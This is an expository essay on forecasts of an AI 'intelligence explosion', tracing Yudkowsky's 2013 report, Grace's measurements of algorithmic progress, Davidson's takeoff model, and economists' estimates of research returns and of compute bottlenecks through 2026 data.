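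Many of the first comments were about style. The report opened with how I. J. Good had changed his name from Isadore Jacob Gudak, and one reader told Yudkowsky to get to the point. Another thought most of it read like a blog post and might put off newcomers expecting a research paper. A third estimated that a competent technical writer could make it fit for a journal within a week. Yudkowsky removed the remarks about Good's life and MIRI's shortage of money, but the paper remained a technical report. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted it in their collection of the 2008 debate, and Häggström recommended it to readers of his blog. In *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, posted two days after the release, Tyler accused Yudkowsky of defending a thesis that he used to drum up support.

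Other readers found problems with the mathematics. The first version illustrated the fizzle with the sum log(w) + log(log(w)) + ..., which Yudkowsky said would converge quickly. But if w is 1,000, the terms are 6.9, 1.9, 0.7 and −0.4, and the next term does not exist because a negative number has no real logarithm. The later version uses log(w + log(w)) instead, which does converge. A reader also asked what a "linear increase in intelligence" could mean when nobody has a numerical scale for intelligence. This objection is serious because a growth curve needs units on both axes.

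Another reader wanted more computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For NP-hard problems, the time needed by every known exact method grows explosively with size. Yudkowsky replied that protein folding can't be NP-hard, because cells do it. Readers pointed out that cells may meet only easy or small cases, and he conceded that small cases can be easy. They also distinguished predicting how a given protein folds from finding a protein that does a given job, which may be much harder.

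Complexity theory can't supply the growth curves that Yudkowsky wanted, though it might suggest where some of them start to flatten. If designing better minds resembles a hard search problem, returns could fall steeply no matter how clever the designer is. But NP-hardness is about the difficulty of finding exact answers in the worst case, and engineers usually need only a good answer to an ordinary case. Chess programs, for example, play very well without solving chess.

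A later critic called the report's model too simple to be useful, comparing it to a physicist's spherical cow, and doubted that returns would behave the same way from far below the human level to far above it. This is a good objection to describing returns with a single k, but a weaker one to the research programme, since a curve can be steep in one place and flat in another. Someone who agreed with the critic added that the important question is whether returns are high enough around the level of the AI systems of the next few decades.

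A few readers suggested experiments. One proposed that teams of two, three and four chess players with known ratings play many games, to measure how much stronger a team is than its members. Another offered to take part. Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to five people scale almost in proportion to their size, and that steep losses begin with groups of a hundred or more. Chess ratings would have been a good way to test his guess about small teams, as well as his use of Kasparov's game against the World.

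### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI who had helped Yudkowsky with his report, carried out the most substantial study that followed directly from it. MIRI published the study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), in August 2013. It explained in *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* that it had collected the data to help answer Yudkowsky's question.

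Grace studied how existing algorithms had improved, because an AI may become more intelligent as quickly as people or machines can improve its algorithms. Her data came from competitions, published records and developers' own tests. Where she could, she estimated how much of the improvement came from faster computers and subtracted it from the total. She called the result a collection of "first glances".

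| Domain | Progress |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions) | 5–15% a year in competitions |
| Chess and Go programs | About 50 Elo points a year in chess and one stone a year in Go, with roughly half due to hardware |
| Physics simulations | Roughly half due to hardware |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year, with an unclear contribution from hardware |
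| Mixed integer programming (optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Speed roughly doubled each year on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks |

Overall, Grace estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms accounted for a third to a half of all progress. Improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

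The gains varied more than the range of 50% to 100% suggests. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months improves by about 59% a year. On a logarithmic scale, satisfiability programs gained between a tenth and a third as much as hardware improving at that rate, and integer programming software gained one and a half times as much. Grace noted that integer programming had drawn attention because it had improved so quickly. Satisfiability programs also looked much faster when researchers chose the test problems afterwards than when competition organisers chose them in advance.

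She warned that things that are easy to measure may improve faster than things that are not. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought the domains had been chosen largely because their data were easiest to obtain. Others added cases that widened the range. On one benchmark, a web browser from July 2012 ran JavaScript programs 134 times as fast as one from September 2002 on the same computer, doubling in speed about every 17 months. But several large companies were competing to make JavaScript faster, and much of the work applied known techniques to a new language. Data compression can't improve like this, because information theory limits how small a file can become.

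The study's main weakness for Yudkowsky's purpose is that it measures how fast algorithms improved but not how fast research effort grew, and estimating r requires both. Grace could rarely find out how many people had worked on a program, or how many of their ideas came from outside. She suggested that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. This is only a rough guess, since it assumes that machine researchers would progress at the human pace, and Grace expected them to be more productive.

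She usefully suggested that anyone predicting whether self-improvement will accelerate should measure progress in the same units as the work that goes into it, since the same progress can look slow on one measure and fast on another. Davidson and colleagues later took much the same approach to AI software.

Hanson saw an early draft on the mailing list and discussed it on his blog. He thought it odd that algorithms should improve about as fast as hardware, since different people work on each in different ways. He suggested that better hardware causes much of the improvement in algorithms, because it lets researchers try more ideas and use methods that were too slow before. If he is right, an AI with a fixed stock of chips would see its software gains dwindle. But the rates Grace found were not very similar, which makes the pattern less puzzling. With so few domains, it would also be hard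 to distinguish a common cause from chance.

### From MIRI to growth models

MIRI did not follow up Grace's study with a larger programme of measurement. It was already shifting its effort to mathematical problems in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One was how a machine could trust a successor it had designed when it can't fully prove that its own reasoning is sound. Someone who already expects an intelligence explosion has good reason to work on these problems and little reason to keep estimating growth curves, as Yudkowsky's argument about the value of research implies.

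Grace continued the empirical work outside MIRI's main programme. In 2014 she and Christiano started AI Impacts, a small project that collects evidence about the future of AI. To study whether growth is smooth or jerky, it searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. By 2020 it had examined about forty trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the previous rate, including the invention of nuclear weapons. The researchers had looked mainly where they expected jumps, so their findings show that large jumps happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

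AI Impacts did not extend Grace's original measurements in the same way. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her range of 50% to 100% "with low confidence". It adds that nobody at the organisation had recently examined the subject carefully, and that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

Economists also studied runaway growth, mostly with models they already used. In 2015 William Nordhaus tested whether data on information technology pointed to an approaching economic singularity and concluded that it was not near. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automating research would make growth accelerate. Their tradition began long before Yudkowsky's report, so their asking a similar question is not evidence that they took it from him.

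Tom Davidson produced the most detailed model of takeoff in 2023, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He built on Jones's equation and on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when companies could afford enough computing to train a human-level AI.

Davidson's model starts with the computation needed to train an AI that could do all the mental work people do. His central guess was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. An AI able to do a fifth of that work, weighted by economic value, would need about one ten-thousandth as much. He defined takeoff as the time between the arrival of an AI that can do a fifth of the work and one that can do all of it. The computation available for training grows as companies spend more and chips improve, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed.

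If these factors together multiplied effective computing by 10 each year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take four years. But in the model, AI takes over more research tasks along the way, which speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. At a steady 30-fold a year, it would take 2.7 years. Diminishing returns and tasks that still require people slow the process. Davidson thought takeoff was about as likely as not to last less than three years, and about 80% likely to last less than ten.

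Researchers at Epoch AI, which began in 2022, helped turn the model into a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions and see the results. This is close to Yudkowsky's second step, since people who disagree can compare their positions in the same equations. Davidson also ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges he considered plausible, which resembles the third step. But he set those ranges using his own judgement about several kinds of evidence, rather than starting with many possible curves and using the history of brains, chess and chips to eliminate them.

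The model also depends on estimating a threshold of computing, the kind of forecast Yudkowsky had criticised in Moravec's case, writing that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". Davidson responded by using a very wide range for the threshold, which reflects the uncertainty but means that the model gives little information about when takeoff will start. Its estimate of how long takeoff lasts depends more on the 10,000-fold gap, which is just as hard to measure.

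Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, where he worked on whether software alone could drive an explosion. Forethought and Epoch AI now do much of the work that Yudkowsky hoped economists would do, though they rely less on distant cases such as apes and compilers. Yudkowsky had to use such cases because few records then linked AI research effort to results. Since then, companies and researchers have published a decade of figures on the computing, staff and algorithms behind neural networks, which make it possible to estimate r for AI research itself.

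## Estimates of the returns on AI research

Epoch AI estimated r for five kinds of software in 2024. Its researchers had detailed records for only one, the chess program Stockfish, and estimated its r at about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other four, they knew only how fast the software had improved on average over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers.

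A single growth rate per field is not enough data to fit a curve. The researchers instead started with a wide range of possible values for r and used each field's growth rate to narrow it. All four central estimates were above 1, but the wide ranges around them included values below 1.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
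| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |

The figure for satisfiability is high even though Grace had found that those programs improved slowly, which can happen if few people joined the field. The vision figure concerns the computing needed to train a program, and the reinforcement-learning figure concerns how much practice a program needs, but the simplest model of a software intelligence explosion depends on the computing needed to run a program. Epoch AI put most weight on chess and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

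### How Forethought reached 1.2

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers and the number of chips stayed fixed. Of Epoch AI's estimates, they considered the one for vision the most relevant to today's AI. It put r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

They raised their estimate for two reasons. First, developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Second, better software makes AI more capable, which measures of efficiency don't capture. Each might double r, so they guessed a value between 1 and 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown fast during past software progress, letting researchers run more experiments every year and try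 methods that worked only on larger machines.

In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden published a follow-up for Forethought that made each adjustment separately.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
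| Researchers can no longer move on to larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the same steps would end at about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The adjustment for smarter AI matters even more, and it requires deciding how many extra copies of an AI researcher a smarter one is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. Half of their estimate therefore depends on the answer to Yudkowsky's old question of how many mediocre researchers it takes to replace a better one.

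They assumed r could be anywhere from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1. Their "~60%" chance that progress would accelerate comes from this calculation. It reflects their uncertainty about r, and more data could change it a lot in either direction.

To estimate the size of the explosion, they imagined an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that software progress would at first be 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. One of their methods treats research effort as the square root of thinking multiplied by the square root of computing, with a penalty for duplicated work among researchers. Thinking 30 times as fast then speeds up progress 5.5-fold, and having 30 times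 as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8-fold. Yudkowsky had also ranked speed above numbers, but in this method the ranking follows directly from the penalty.

They also guessed that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits, with r falling steadily to zero on the way. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the gains from more computing power. In their central case, growth accelerates and then slows after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. They thought 30 years of progress in one year would require a new kind of AI or implausibly large gains in efficiency.

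Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion, because companies spend months training their best models. Eth and Davidson answered that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a model with 10 times the effective computing in a third of the time. This works only while runs keep getting shorter, and Ord doubts that such delays can shrink towards zero. Eth and Davidson concluded that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

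### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. Better software can greatly increase the amount of thinking done on a fixed stock of chips, but it may not increase the number of experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2.

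When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits output, just as extra bakers can't make more bread without more flour. If thinking and experiments count equally in AI research today and σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of thinking would multiply research effort by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

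| σ | Most that unlimited thinking could multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing, is 0.83, adding labor alone could raise research effort at most about 30-fold. It quotes researchers at Epoch AI who argued that any acceleration would last only until computing became the bottleneck, though they knew of no good estimate of how soon that would be. When σ is below 1, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow. A 30-fold rise in effort could still change a great deal before then, but a twofold rise probably would not.

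Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much more computing the companies used per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make thinking and computing strong substitutes. An intelligence explosion would then be possible if r is above 1.

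Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then happen only if ideas got so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one on their own. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible.

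Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts included people who were not researchers, and some of the wages came from job advertisements. They had no record of how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption largely determines the second result, because it fixes the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run. Each experiment became far more expensive, but by assumption the companies ran as many as before, so the data were almost bound to make experiments look irreplaceable. They warned that this estimate could be badly wrong.

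The true ratio may have been very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would do little harm to either result if the ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. The figure of 2.58 has a separate problem, because taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct.

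Other evidence suggests that experiments are hard to replace. Josephson (2025) reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the new methods that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and check.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get round much of the shortage of computing by checking experiments for mistakes before running them, stopping them once the answer was clear, and predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of ability, doubling software efficiency doubles both the thinking and the number of experiments that the same chips can supply. Both inputs grow at the same rate, so the value of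 σ hardly matters.

But if every experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, and the company uses its efficiency gains to make that model effectively larger, the number of experiments stays the same. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough, and company accounts don't contain that information.

### Why r is hard to pin down

AI companies increased their research staff and computing power together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that algorithms were improving 3- to 4-fold a year, while research labour was growing 1.6-fold, after a correction for duplicated work, and hardware 4-fold. If labour caused all of the improvement, r would be between about 2.3 and 3, but if hardware caused all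 of it, extra research labour would add almost nothing.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, the central estimate was above 1, as it was for vision and reinforcement learning. They then measured effort by OpenAI's computing and staff, which had grown about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year respectively since late 2022. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency had only tripled each year, which makes r slightly less than 1.

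That figure for r, the returns to research effort, applies when research staff and computing power both grow. In a software intelligence explosion, only cognitive labour grows, and it has a third of the weight. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 1, r must be divided by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. Dividing by three instead would have lowered their final figure to about 0.5. They argued that the most important experiments are as large as the best models, and that growth in computing had not let companies run more of those. This defence is reasonable, but it resembles the assumption under which Whitfill and Wu found that thinking can't replace experiments. If small experiments are enough, thinking may be a good substitute, but then the enormous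 growth in computing explains some of the past progress. So an assumption that strengthens one part of the case for an explosion tends to weaken another.

The measures of effort also leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came largely from research on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspected that academic research had grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, though progress may have sped up with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

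Jones's equation may not apply to such large changes. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might multiply them a thousandfold within a few years. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress with enough researchers. But even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their ability, and Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

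They concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing data and should run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing and compare what they discover, or check whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test needs as much computing as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it at full scale. The returns on research, r, probably fall as software improves, so even a precise estimate for today might not hold by the time AI can do all the research.

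### The feedback loop in 2026

People still do much of the work of AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham, an economist at the AI testing organisation METR, and eight co-authors published an estimate of how much AI now speeds up that work. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Tripling either the computing power used for training or the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points to the score.

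Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so research effort must triple each time efficiency does to keep progress at the same pace. For AI to sustain this pace without more people or chips, the 7 points gained from each tripling of efficiency would have to triple research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%, and a larger increase per point would make progress accelerate.

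The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would not quite double research effort, so progress driven by AI alone would slow down.

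The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in both numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort depends on staff in the same proportion, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

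One correction would instead favour an explosion. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and if the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine points, the recent rate would be about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, the threshold is about 18% at 2.5-fold and about 7% at 10-fold. The calculation supports their conclusion that the loop probably can't yet sustain itself, but it is weak evidence of how close the loop is to doing so.

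The signs that the loop is getting stronger come mostly from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and a 100-fold rise means little without the starting share, which OpenAI did not give. These companies also benefit when people believe their systems work.

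Outside estimates are lower. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These figures are also self-reported, and an earlier METR trial that measured experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. METR also compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their gains flattened out after they had spent a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's did.

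Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would only measure how much faster researchers work with today's AI. If AI doubled the pace of research and then had no further effect, progress would not keep accelerating. To test for an intelligence explosion, companies would have to measure how much more each new model speeds up research than the previous one did. Companies have not published what share of their research spending goes on running AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues would need for a better estimate.

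Even a strong loop may depend on growing computing power. The same paper cites a finding that algorithms for training language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms need ever larger machines, software progress would stall with a fixed supply of chips. But researchers may have developed such algorithms because their machines were growing. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that suit smaller machines.

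### The estimates and the three scenarios of 2013

Many estimates of r are near or below 1, as people who expected an intelligence fizzle might have predicted. But progress could still be dramatic with r below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and fully automated research takes a month to double software quality the first time. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which a machine as able as von Neumann changes little, requires a much lower r, a small initial speed-up, or a σ far below 1.

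The intelligence combustion that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson looks closest to how AI companies grow now. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and researchers, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger model and show that it could produce acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The acceleration would be slower because it requires building chips and power stations, and suppliers would share in the gains. They also think that AI may improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes much less.

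Davidson and Houlden forecast a milder intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did. He allowed for a rise to superintelligence in days or seconds, while they give about a 10% chance that ten years of progress would fit into four months. They also start from AI that can already replace a company's whole research staff, whereas he thought a much less capable system might be enough. The 2026 evidence fits better with his prediction that k would rise with ability, so that slow, steady progress could precede a takeoff. If each point of ability is now adding more to research than the last one did, a feedback loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold without any change in how AI works.
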